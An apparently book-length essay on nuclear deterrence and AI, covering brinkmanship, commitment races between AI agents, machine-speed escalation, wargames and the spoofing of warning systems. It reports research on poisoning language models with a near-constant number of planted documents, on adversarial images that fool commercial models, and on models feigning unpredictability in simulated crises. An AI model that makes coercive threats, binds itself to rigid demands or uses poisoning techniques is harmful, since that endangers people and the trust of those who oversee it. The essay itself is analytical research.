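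He illustrated the idea with an imaginary black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, and on an unlucky number the box starts a total war. Its owner cannot stop it until the rival meets a demand. Suppose Northland uses a box with a 0.2% daily chance of war to make Southland leave the island. If Southland needs two days to withdraw, Northland's expected loss is about 4 (0.4% of 1,000), less than the 10 it hopes to gain. If Southland holds out for ten days, its expected loss is about 20, so it would do better to leave at once and lose 10. With a 1% daily chance, Northland's expected loss would be about 20 even if Southland withdrew in two days, so starting the box would be foolish.

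To deter a rival, uncertainty has to come from something a government does not control, rather than from doubt about its intentions. Schelling warned that a government which says it may or may not fight, depending on how it feels at the time, has admitted that it can still back down. The rival will probably guess that it would.

### If machines removed the accidents

Much of the chance in Schelling's account comes from the failures described earlier, such as false alarms, lost messages and committees whose decisions depend on who is in the room. If superintelligent systems eliminated these failures, both sides would know that fighting over the island could not lead to nuclear war unless somebody chose it. Crises would be safer, but a state losing the local fight would lose a way to frighten its opponent into stopping.

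That state would have a reason to restore the chance, perhaps by building something like Schelling's box. Even a superintelligence that knew all of Northland's plans could not predict a truly random device, so this threat could work against a rival that would see through feigned madness. But Southland would have to believe that the box was connected to real weapons and that Northland had no hidden way to switch it off.

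Southland could also build its own box. If each box had a 0.2% chance of starting a war each day and neither side withdrew, the chance of war would reach about 11% in 30 days. Perfectly rational governments might foresee this and agree not to build such devices. They might also each hope the other would give in on the first day.

Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, expects imperfect AI to make crises more random by speeding up decisions, spreading false information and giving attackers more networks to break into. He accepts that an automatic launch system might have some deterrent value, because a rival would know what would trigger it and gain little by testing its owner's nerve. A leader might also find it less humiliating to retreat from a danger that no human opponent controlled. But nobody could call the machine off, and an enemy or a third party might trigger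 it with false signals. Johnson concludes that the risks outweigh any advantage in bargaining. He acknowledges that his argument is mostly deductive, since there is little evidence about how nuclear crises escalate.

Johnson also argues that leaders tend to underestimate the risk of accidents, partly because they overrate their control over events and partly because, as Jervis also found, they imagine the enemy as more disciplined than it is. This makes brinkmanship worse for everyone. If the true risk of war over the whole crisis is 2% but Southland's president believes it is 0.5%, the president stays on the island, expecting to lose 5 instead of the 10 from leaving, when the true expected loss from staying is 20. An adviser that estimated the risk correctly would make Southland easier to frighten, and Northland could get its way with less danger. Such an adviser would also tell Northland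 when its own brinkmanship was too dangerous to be worth it.

### What happened when leaders tried it

Richard Nixon hoped that a frightening reputation would help him end the Vietnam War. His aide H. R. Haldeman later recalled him describing a "Madman Theory", in which North Vietnam would believe that he might do anything, including using nuclear weapons. In October 1969 Nixon ordered a secret nuclear alert to worry Soviet leaders into pressing North Vietnam to settle. Over about two and a half weeks, American forces raised their readiness in ways that the Soviet Union was likely to notice but the American public was not. Towards the end, nuclear-armed B-52 bombers patrolled the far north.

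The alert produced no visible concession from Moscow or Hanoi. In *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003), Scott Sagan and the historian Jeremi Suri stressed how unclear the signal was and how dangerous some of the military activity became. Even senior commanders did not know what the alert was for. The Soviet Union was in a serious border conflict with China that autumn, so its leaders could have thought the alert concerned China. Feigned madness may be especially hard to interpret, because the rival has to work out both whether the supposed madman is mad and what he wants.

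Samuel Seitz and Caitlin Talmadge reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of cases in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (2020). They found that madman tactics usually fail because targets often misread the signal or do not believe it, and those who do believe it doubt that an unstable leader will leave them alone once they give in. Some of today's language models have still feigned unpredictability in simulated crises.

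The statistical evidence is also mostly unfavourable to the idea that seeming mad deters attacks. McManus (2020), in *Crazy Like a Fox*, measured leaders' reputations by how often news reports used words for madness to describe them. She compared more than 62,000 yearly pairings of leaders to see who started military disputes with whom. Other states challenged leaders with a reputation for madness more often, and the effect was much larger for leaders with a strong reputation than for those with a slight one.

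McManus also examined 759 disputes that had already begun. The challenged state responded with military action of its own in about 42% of them, and it was more likely to do so if the challenger had a strong reputation for madness. A slight reputation made a military response less likely, but only when the challenger had less than about 40% of the two countries' combined military strength. This last result comes from a correction McManus published after finding a coding error in her data on military strength. The error did not affect most of her other conclusions.

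These results could partly reflect other things that made the leaders dangerous. Strong reputations for madness are rare, and Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 pairings with the most influence on the first result. Other governments had good reasons to confront him after he invaded Kuwait, whatever they thought of his sanity. The result held up in several checks, including one that used only news sources from outside the United States, and McManus accounted for how many disputes each leader had recently started.

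She suspects that a commitment problem explains why madness backfires. Suppose Southland thinks there is a 4% chance that Northland will stand firm over the island. According to the earlier table, Southland should back down. But suppose Southland also believes that Northland is unstable and that giving in would encourage it to attack again, adding a 5% chance of nuclear war that Southland could avoid by standing firm now. Backing down would then have an expected loss of about 50, compared with about 30 for standing firm, so Southland's belief that Northland is a little mad leads it to stand firm.

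A human leader who seems too reckless to back down also seems too reckless to keep a promise. An AI system might avoid this problem because it could be rigid about one demand and completely reliable about everything else. If rivals could inspect its code, they would know that meeting the demand would end the matter. The failure of human leaders who seemed reckless is therefore weak evidence that a machine could not win concessions by binding itself.

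### A race to commit

If the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, both drivers have a reason to do it early. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo worked out what this might mean for AI systems. He described agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions as both bullies and cowards. They threaten others whenever doing so is likely to benefit them, and they give in to believable threats unless they have a reputation to protect.

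An agent of this kind gains by committing itself before its rival does, though not necessarily earlier in clock time. If Northland's AI learns that Southland's has already bound itself, it will adjust, even if it learns this years later. Each system therefore has an incentive to commit before it learns what the other has done. But committing early also means committing with little information about the world, the rival or the theory of bargaining.

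Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide to punish bullies severely but define bullying slightly differently. One expects rivals to respect the Nash bargaining solution, which is the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

Suppose the two systems, A and B, have 100 units of land to divide. A can use all of it, but B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, because that division maximizes the product of their shares (50 × 50 = 2,500). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two-thirds of the most each could use. If A has committed to fight for 67 and B for 50, their demands total 117, and they go to war over the extra 17 units even though each chose a defensible rule.

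Kokotajlo argues that even systems clever enough to see this coming might be under pressure to commit, because whichever waits to learn more may find that the other has already moved. They might also make their commitments early, before they were wise enough to make them well. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and says that things would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to the threat. He presents the argument tentatively and says that disaster is not the default outcome.

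### Could capable rivals avoid the crash?

One reason for hope is that early AI systems might be bad at making believable commitments. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that systems built by today's methods are large and opaque, and rivals trained separately might understand each other less well than people do, since people share an evolutionary history that shaped them for cooperation. A system that could not prove its commitment would gain nothing from making one, so it would have less reason to rush into one. But the essay also notes that a simple automatic mechanism is easier to verify than a whole mind. The easiest commitments to prove may therefore be crude ones, like "fight unless we get 67", which leave little room for a rival with a different idea of fairness.

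Capable agents might also refuse to reward threats. If Southland always stood firm against a rival that had thrown out its steering wheel, Northland would get −1,000 for throwing out its own, so it would keep the wheel. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the developers of functional decision theory, expects very capable agents to reason roughly this way, so that nobody would bother to threaten them. Kokotajlo has said he is less sure that a good solution exists, even in theory. A policy of never giving in works well if the rival knows about it before committing, but it guarantees a crash if the rival has already committed. The two sides may also disagree about what counts as a threat, as A and B did.

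Solutions proposed with confidence have proved fragile. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an agent could resist the pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from growing into a disaster, a more modest and probably more achievable aim.

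In 2013, Yudkowsky suggested that an agent can sometimes accept less than it considers fair, provided it refuses often enough that the rival gains nothing by asking for more. Suppose an even split would give A 50 units and war would leave it with −1,000. If A demands 67 and B refuses at random 1.6% of the time, A expects about 49.9 (0.984 × 67 − 0.016 × 1,000), slightly less than from an even split, so it has no reason to insist. Even if A had already bound itself to demand 67, the chance of war would be 1.6%, instead of 100% if B always refused. Schelling had earlier argued that if a threatened punishment is enormous, a small probability of carrying it out can be enough, and a larger one only adds to the danger.

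The two sides could also make a clash less destructive. A and B might agree in advance that if their demands were incompatible, each would take only what the other had left for it. A would get 50, B would get 33, and the disputed 17 units would stay empty. Both would be far better off than in a war. But making a clash less destructive might tempt them to demand more. If A asked for 90, it would still get 50, while B would be left with 10. In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied a way to avoid this problem, in which each side's representative bargains exactly as it would have without the agreement and only the consequences of failure change. Neither side then loses by agreeing, so a perfectly rational system should accept if it can verify that the other's representative will bargain as before.

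All of these rules have to be in place before the demands clash, and A and B might adopt them too late. A government or an early AI system could make a rigid commitment years before anyone built a superintelligence, and a much wiser successor might be unable to undo it.

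## Does machine speed leave less time to decide, or more?

During the false alarm of November 1979, Brzezinski believed that President Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. An AI system that thinks much faster than people could do far more thinking in those minutes. It could also help carry out an attack that is over before the president hears about it.

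### Where the minutes go

A missile from a silo in Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States. One from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps 10 to 15 minutes, or less. Flight times this short force a president to hurry only if the country has a policy of launch under attack, which Southland might adopt to avoid losing the missiles in its silos. If Southland's submarines can retaliate whatever happens, its president can wait for the explosions, find out who caused them and respond the next day.

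Suppose Northland's missiles take 30 minutes to arrive and Southland wants to be able to launch before then. With invented but plausible numbers, its time might divide up like this:

| Step | Minutes with human analysts | Minutes with analysis 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 2 | 2 |
| Analysts judge whether it is real | 5 | Almost 0 |
| Officers reach the president and explain | 3 | 3 |
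| Orders go out and the missiles get clear of their silos | 8 | 8 |
| Left for the president to decide | 12 | 17 |

AI gives the president five extra minutes to decide. Making it a million times faster would add almost nothing, because the other steps depend on satellites, people and rockets. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, hopes for such a gain. In the ChinaTalk podcast interview *Nukes and AI*, he says that faster detection and analysis could give a president more time to consider riding out an attack instead of launching.

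Faster analysis would be less welcome if Northland's missiles came from a submarine 15 minutes away. With human analysts, the steps other than the president's decision take 18 minutes, so Southland cannot launch in time and has to ride out the attack. With AI analysis, those steps take 13 minutes, which makes a launch possible but leaves the president only two minutes to decide.

### A week of thought in ten minutes

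A system that thinks at 1,000 times human speed can do about a week's worth of human thinking in ten minutes. It could compare an alarm with every known false one, check the warning software for faults and work through hundreds of innocent explanations. Much of the haste that frightened people in 1979 would disappear, at least for the machine. But deadlines change how some current language models behave in simulated crises, so speed may not prevent rash decisions.

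But the evidence arrives no faster than before. In the earlier example, when an alarm showed five missiles during a severe crisis, a perfect reasoner put the chance of a real attack at about 15%. A week of thinking about the same satellite data might not change that estimate. Suppose a ground radar would detect 95% of real attacks and give a false alarm 2% of the time when there was no attack. If the radar detects missiles, the chance of a real attack rises to about 89%. If it detects nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. But the radar cannot detect missiles below the horizon, so Southland has to wait for any missiles to rise above it.

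If a state uses AI only for advice, the AI also has to explain its conclusions to a president who thinks at human speed. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a two-minute briefing fits about 300 words. The president could accept a summary of a week's analysis in that time but could not check it.

If the rivals were themselves AI systems, they would not have this problem. If their data centres were 8,000 kilometres apart, a message and its reply would take about 80 milliseconds through optical fibre. They could exchange 7,500 messages in ten minutes and do more than a minute's worth of human thinking between one message and the next. They could clear up a misunderstanding long before a missile landed, provided each had some reason to believe the other.

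### How a fast rival uses up the time

Northland can also use AI to attack faster. Suppose its conventional forces need 48 hours to find and destroy Southland's command posts, and Southland's government needs six hours to gather reports, meet and agree on a response. The government can go through that process eight times before it loses control of its forces. If AI shortens the campaign to four hours, Northland will destroy the command posts before the government can agree on its first response.

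Horowitz thinks fear of such a war could push a government into launching on warning. He adds that hurried people rely more on intuition than on deliberate reasoning. The danger is greater where nuclear and conventional forces share communications, because an attack meant to win a conventional battle could also cut off the nuclear forces. But he also points out that nuclear powers already plan for sudden conventional defeat, and that losing quickly would not necessarily destroy their ability to deter a nuclear attack.

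Attacks on computer networks can be faster still. If Northland's malware could disable Southland's launch communications within ten seconds, a president would have almost no time to decide what to do, but an AI defender could do nearly three hours' worth of human thinking. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, argued in 2020 that defenders will have to leave people out of such decisions because waiting for them would make the defence fail. A mistake by software that blocks malicious traffic may do little harm, but software that counterattacks could start a larger conflict.

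As the machines get faster, the person who approves their actions accounts for a larger share of the delay. Suppose a headquarters takes 55 minutes to analyse an attack and a general takes five minutes to approve the response. Removing the general would save about 8% of the time, which hardly seems worth the danger. If AI does the analysis 1,000 times faster, it takes 3.3 seconds, but the general still takes five minutes, so removing the general would make the response about 92 times faster.

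Some Chinese scholars use the term battlefield "singularity" for the point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to control, and some Americans call such fighting "hyperwar", according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank. CNAS warns that competition could push commanders to hand control to machines even though the commanders might then be unable to limit or end the war.

The pressure is weaker for a nuclear launch, at least for a state whose forces can survive an attack. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear and AI policy in the US government, says in the ChinaTalk interview that leaving the first nuclear decision to the president has little downside for the United States beyond "a very stressful few minutes". Removing the president from that decision would add a large risk for almost no military benefit.

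A person can also remain in charge while having less and less to decide. The Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited* (2020) expects American modernisation plans to leave people with the final authority to launch, while machines do most of the work of judging the enemy's intentions and narrowing the possible responses. Johnson argues that tools that replace human critical thinking, empathy and intuition in this way would be "fundamentally destabilizing".

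Horowitz cites experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick that suggest how such an approver might fail. In a monitoring task, people helped by a very reliable but imperfect computer did worse than people without one. They missed events that the computer did not flag, and they followed its advice even when their training and accurate instruments contradicted it. A president with two minutes to decide would have less chance than the volunteers to catch such an error.

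### Fourteen seconds in Chicago

Speed creates a different problem when automated systems react to one another. Suppose Northland and Southland each answer every attack with 1.2 times its force. After 20 responses, the attacks are about 38 times as strong as the first. If each response takes six hours, this takes five days, and both governments have plenty of time to notice and change the rule for responding. If each response takes one second, it is over in 20 seconds, and neither government has time to change the rule. The rule still causes the escalation, because if each side answered with only 0.8 times the force, the fighting would die away at either speed.

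The stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows how this can happen with programs that nobody designed to cause harm. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a large investment fund began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to American regulators, its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began selling too. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

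Between 2:41 and just before 2:45:28, the price of the contracts fell by more than 5%. In the last 14 seconds of that period, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but added only about 200 to their holdings. At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds, and buyers returned when the pause ended.

Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, and some sold for a penny. By about 3 p.m. most prices had nearly recovered, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the strangest trades. The Chicago exchange disputed that the fund's program was to blame.

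War differs from the trading case in some ways that make war look worse. The exchange had authority over every trader and had installed its safeguard in advance, whereas no one can order two hostile states to stop for five seconds. Nobody can undo a missile strike the way the exchanges could cancel trades. Cheap shares also attract buyers, who push the price back up, but an escalating war has no equally dependable restraint.

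In other respects, war is safer than a stock market. A trade takes a fraction of a second, but ships take days to cross an ocean and missiles take minutes to reach their targets. These delays act as natural pauses, though not in attacks on networks. The trading programs were also very simple. A superintelligence would probably notice that its own sales were driving down the price and stop. But against an equally capable rival determined to win, it might understand the spiral perfectly and still judge that whichever side paused first would lose.

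### A wargame about thinking machines

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) explored these dangers through a wargame set in a future East Asia, where the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance China, the region's strongest power. All four had AI and autonomous weapons. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, described its question as whether a conflict can also escalate at machine speed if states make decisions at machine speed.

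In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's move-by-move account, China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that disconnected a Chinese aircraft carrier from the AI system that advised China's commanders, but this had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. China only watched as Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to work without human approval.

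China's AI next sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft.

Nobody had died until Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China then fired missiles at their fleets, causing damage and casualties, and the fleets withdrew out of range. China declared victory. The game stopped there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

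Before the game, Wong and her colleagues wondered whether robots might destroy each other without people caring much. She said the first human deaths "really raised the temperature". RAND reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much freedom they gave their machines to show resolve. RAND thought machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that a rival wanted to de-escalate.

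RAND expected the least escalation when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, because people could step in and had less reason to retaliate over a lost machine than over lost lives. Japan and the United States operated roughly this way. China did the reverse, letting AI make many decisions while people crewed its submarine. However, the more cautious arrangement left Japan and the United States reacting to China's moves.

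The game is useful for finding possible dangers, but it is weak evidence of how likely they are, because it was a single game about a conventional conflict and other players might have behaved differently. In the Sasakawa account, the biggest steps also look more like misjudgements than the result of machine speed. People on one side chose to sink the submarine after deciding they had tolerated enough, and neither side understood what losses the other would accept.

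A later set of games points to a smaller effect. In early 2023, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran crisis simulations in which they randomly varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI. According to their paper, *Algorithmic Stability*, the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy, which combined diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools in every version. These games are better evidence than a single game about whether people respond differently to a rival that uses AI, but they did not test what happens when machines on both sides act before people can respond.

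### Which states would feel rushed?

Horowitz worked on new military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. In his 2026 article, he expects vulnerable states to be the most tempted by automation, because a state that trusts its second-strike force can wait, however fast its rival is.

His argument also depends on how well people understand the technology. He describes three periods. People may trust a new technology more than it deserves, then trust it too little after accidents or disappointments, even though it has improved. With experience, their trust comes closer to its real performance. A warning system that could save five minutes would be dangerous in the first period if officers stopped questioning it, and wasted in the second if they ignored it. In the American Civil War, Union generals were slow to adopt repeating rifles that already worked well, which probably made their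 army less effective.

In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a Texas National Security Review interview about the article, Horowitz describes an experiment he published with Lauren Kahn. People who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and those who knew more judged it better. This kind of learning is difficult for nuclear war because developers have to train warning systems largely on simulated attacks. Horowitz replies that human officers have to train on the same simulations.

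He also expects autocratic governments to take more risks. A ruler who fears officers might disobey could see AI as a way to have fewer people between the leader and the weapons. This would remove some of the slow, doubtful people who stopped earlier false alarms.

Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to test his theory. It would explain why the United States has shown little interest in automating launch decisions, but Russia is harder to explain. It has one of the world's two largest arsenals, yet it kept Perimeter and has worked on Poseidon, an unmanned nuclear-armed underwater vehicle. In the interview, Horowitz concedes that Russia and China have worried for decades about an American attack on their leaders, and that perhaps only the United States has a fully reliable second-strike force. If so, his theory is less reassuring than it first appears, because most nuclear powers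 could have a reason to hurry.

The theory also assumes that a second-strike force stays secure as AI improves. If better sensors found Southland's submarines, even a confident government could again have only 30 minutes to decide.

### Promises of human control

In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and each government included this in its account of the meeting. Vaddi, who worked on the issue at the White House, told ChinaTalk that he "wouldn't call it an agreement", but he considered it a success that both sides stated the same intention. Paul Scharre and Michael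 Depp, interviewed by War on the Rocks (2026), call it a valuable first step.

Horowitz says in the Texas National Security Review interview that the little available information suggests Russia is also sceptical of letting machines decide, despite Perimeter and Poseidon. He says he has no idea what North Korea thinks. The US Congress has since gone somewhat further than the 2022 promise. Vaddi says its language refers to positive human action in carrying out nuclear decisions, which might require a person to act at each stage and not only at the top.

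These promises still allow hasty decisions. A human remains in control even if a president launches on a computer's warning after two minutes, or an officer has permission to fire if communications fail. Vaddi describes a possible future where a president approves one option and autonomous weapons already in the region then choose when to strike each target. The president would have made the nuclear decision only once, perhaps hours before the last weapon struck.

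Rivals also cannot easily check that a promise is being kept. During the Cold War, states were reluctant to let inspectors count their missiles, and Horowitz doubts that any state would let a rival examine the software in its nuclear command system. Even if Northland let Southland's inspectors watch an officer approve a test launch, the inspectors would not know whether the system could work without the officer. Northland could also change the software after they left. Measuring how much an officer relied on the machine's advice would be even harder.

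Horowitz thinks leaders have their own reason to keep these promises, because they like being able to back down and would lose that option by handing the decision to a machine. This is a good reason to trust the promises when leaders expect to survive the first hours of a war. It is weaker when they fear being killed in the first minutes, since they would then lose control whether or not they had delegated it.

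Horowitz also suggests an agreement on autonomous weapons modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which helped the American and Soviet navies avoid misunderstandings. States would tell each other about autonomous systems they had deployed and report accidents. A rival could check these notices against what it saw at sea or in the air, without inspecting any software. Horowitz expects this to work best in peacetime. In a crisis, a state told that an attack was an accident might have only minutes to decide whether to believe it.

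## Could a rival deceive a superintelligent warning system?

A perfect reasoner that starts from false information will reach false conclusions. Faulty chips and sunlight on clouds have accidentally given warning centres false information, but a rival could do it on purpose, choosing what to fake and when. Stanislav Petrov doubted his alarm partly because it showed only five missiles. A rival forging an attack would know what a real one should look like and could fake several hundred missiles.

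Better reasoning helps only if the deception leaves some trace. If Northland could feed all of Southland's sensors a flawless recording of an empty sky, a superintelligence would see the same empty sky as a human officer. It might still suspect a trick, but it would have to work out how likely one was.

### How much an alarm proves

Suppose that in a tense year the chance of a Northland attack on any given night is 1 in 10,000. Southland's satellites detect 99% of real attacks and give a false alarm on 0.1% of nights without one. Over a million such nights, the satellites would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give about 1,000 false alarms. A single alarm therefore has about a 9% chance of being real (99 ÷ 1,099).

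If we add a ground radar that has the same error rates but errs independently, the satellites and the radar would both detect about 98 of the 100 attacks, and both would give a false alarm on the same night only about once in the million nights. If both report missiles, the chance of a real attack is about 99%. If only the satellites do, the chance is about 0.1%.

If a rival can trigger the satellites and the radar at once, the radar may add no information. Suppose all of the satellites' false alarms came from someone who always triggered the radar too. About 1,000 false alarms would then appear on both systems, and the chance that an alarm on both meant a real attack would still be about 9%. The table shows what happens when faked alarms are rarer and the ordinary errors stay independent.

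| How often someone fakes an attack on both sensors | Chance that an attack reported by both is real |
|---|---|
| Never | 99% |
| One night in a million | 98% |
| One night in 100,000 | 90% |
| One night in 10,000 | 49% |
| One night in 1,000 | 9% |

Adding sensors would barely change the last two rows if the deceiver could trigger the new sensors too. When faked attacks are as common as real ones, an alarm from every sensor means there is about a 50% chance that the attack is real.

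A perfect reasoner would account for the risk of deception, but it would have very little history from which to estimate that risk. If Southland assumes one faked attack in a million nights but the true rate is one in 10,000, it will be 98% sure of an attack when it should be only 49% sure.

The deceiver can also choose when to act. In a severe crisis, when the chance of a real attack might be 1 in 100, a 1 in 10,000 risk of deception would leave Southland 99% sure that a warning was real. Southland should expect more deception during a crisis, when it would work best, but would again have to guess how much more.

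### What a rival could fake

Spoofing means feeding false signals to a rival's sensors or analysts to mislead it. A warning centre receives only what its receivers, software and communication lines pass on, so a rival that got into any of them might fake missiles or hide real ones. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, argue that if a faulty component or a misplaced training tape can put a false attack on NORAD's screens, it must be technically possible for someone to do so deliberately. They add that a real attacker would need good intelligence and careful planning, and that NORAD recovered from its mistakes.

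A rival could also corrupt the data used to train an AI system. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested how many planted documents it takes to give a language model a hidden flaw that disrupts its answers. About 250 documents were enough, though 100 were not, for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The attack worked even on the largest model, which was trained on so much more clean text that the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

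These models were small by current standards, and a subtler flaw, such as a habit of misreading one type of missile, might be harder to plant. A military would choose its training data more carefully than a company that copies text from the web, but it would have little to choose from. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations points out in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025) that nobody has carried out a nuclear attack since 1945. According to the version of her article on the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, a warning AI would probably have to learn from missile tests, space tracking and synthetic data. Rivals carry out many of those missile tests, so they partly control what the system learns about them.

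Attackers can also alter what the AI sees without touching its training. Tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to a person, can make an image classifier name the wrong object. Researchers have known about this weakness for more than a decade, and current models still have it. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and an altered picture of a pizza as elephants. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate their method, so the examples do not show how often it works.

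Using several models to check one another may not solve the problem. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) tested one way of altering images against 24 image-reading models, including ten leading commercial systems. The method needed no access to the models' inner workings and succeeded much more often than earlier ones. If Southland bought three models from three companies, one altered image might fool all of them.

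Engineers can make a classifier more robust by training it on altered pictures. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined 21 classifiers built to resist such changes and found that resistance did not guarantee that a classifier would sort images as people do. Independent models were also hard to find. The researchers took 24 of the top-ranked robust classifiers from a public leaderboard but had to exclude seven because they were identical or closely related to models already in the study.

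A missile warning system is much harder to deceive than a chatbot. It relies on satellite heat measurements rather than photographs of animals, and a rival cannot send it thousands of test images to see which ones fool it. Still, the picture experiments show that a very capable system can keep strange blind spots. A superintelligence might find and remove its own, but a rival superintelligence would be looking for them too.

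Forged messages and videos can deceive people without tampering with any sensor, and the idea is older than today's AI. Gartzke and Lindsay describe CANOPY WING, a secret American Cold War programme known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained. The documents allegedly described computer-simulated voices that would give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines.

Such forgeries are now cheap to make. Dumbacher cites a fake video from 2022 in which President Zelensky told Ukrainians to lay down their arms, and one from 2023 in which President Putin announced a full mobilisation. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says someone imitated the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to try to get information from other officials. It adds that AI-generated half-truths surrounded the short conflict in May 2025 between India and Pakistan, both nuclear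 powers.

In most of these cases the target could check the forgery within hours, but a president facing a missile alarm has minutes. Dumbacher notes that American officials trying to confirm an attack may look at social media and foreign news as well as classified data. A forged video could then act as the second sensor in the calculation and seem to confirm a false alarm. It could also make a real event look worse, for example by leading an American president to mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack.

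### Who would gain?

An attacker might want to hide a real strike by silencing Southland's satellites and radar. If neither detects anything and Southland trusts them, its estimate of the chance of an attack falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100 million. If Southland allows a 1% chance that an attacker could silence both, the estimate is still only about 1 in a million. Both estimates are too low for anyone to alert the president, even if missiles are already in the air.

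Northland could get a similar result by making Southland distrust its alarms. If Northland triggered a false satellite alarm one night in ten, an alarm from the satellites alone would soon indicate only about a 0.1% chance of an attack. But Southland would probably notice the interference and might prepare for war in response.

A third party might instead want a war between the other two. Cold War strategists called this catalytic war. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* (2026), Herbert Lin of Stanford University argues that language models take little expertise to use, so many more people can now produce convincing false information. He describes three hypothetical crises: one involving Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and one involving a NATO exercise in Europe.

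The third party only has to raise Southland's estimate of the chance of attack above its threshold for striking first. If that threshold is 5%, faking a single satellite alarm in an ordinary week would be enough, because the alarm would raise the estimate to 9%. If the threshold is 40%, the third party would have to fake two independent warnings or wait for a crisis. The protected missiles that make Southland less afraid of Northland therefore also make it harder for anyone else to provoke Southland into striking first.

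Northland would find it difficult to clear its name. It could tell Southland that it had launched nothing, but an attacker would say the same. Gartzke and Lindsay expect that a state that finds an intruder in its command network during a crisis will have few suspects. This usually makes the culprit easier to identify, but it also means that the victim is likely to blame its rival if a third party has made the intrusion look like the rival's work. Suppose that nine in ten intrusions that look like the rival's work really are. A perfect reasoner would put the probability of the rival's guilt at 90% each time, and in one case out of ten it would be threatening the wrong country.

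Provoking a nuclear war would also endanger the third party, which might suffer from the fallout or face both rivals if they discovered the trick. Most governments would have little to gain. A group that wanted both countries destroyed would be harder to deter, as would an AI system with copies far from the fighting.

A state might also fake a threat simply to paralyse its rival. It could do this without forging an attack, by making the rival distrust its own weapons. Gartzke and Lindsay consider a deception in which a state plants signs of an intrusion that never happened. Southland might then give way in a dispute because it wrongly believed its launch orders would not get through.

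### What should a state do with warnings it doubts?

Suppose Southland will launch on warning only if it is at least 60% sure of an attack. If it ignored the possibility of deception, two alarms would make it 99% sure, and it would launch. If it thinks someone fakes an attack one night in 10,000, the same alarms make it only 49% sure, so it waits. Knowing that a rival can deceive it makes Southland less likely to start a war by mistake.

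It also makes Southland slower to react to a real attack. If most of Southland's missiles are in silos, it might look for a way to retaliate that doesn't depend on the president believing a warning in time, such as delegating launch authority in advance.

Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that a government with trusted officers and a clear line of succession can delegate to lower commanders or make sure that a civilian successor survives. The United States has done both at various times. The Soviet Union had neither that trust nor a clear succession, so it built Perimeter instead. Long suggests that a leader in a similar position might be attracted to an AI that would imitate his judgement and decide after his death. Nobody knows whether such an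 imitation is possible or how faithful it would be, and Long considers it extremely risky.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. It also allows that delegating to AI could make decisions more rational, though that would not help much against forged inputs. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025), just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly said they intend to keep human control over nuclear use. Even those states might abandon that promise if their governments were frightened.

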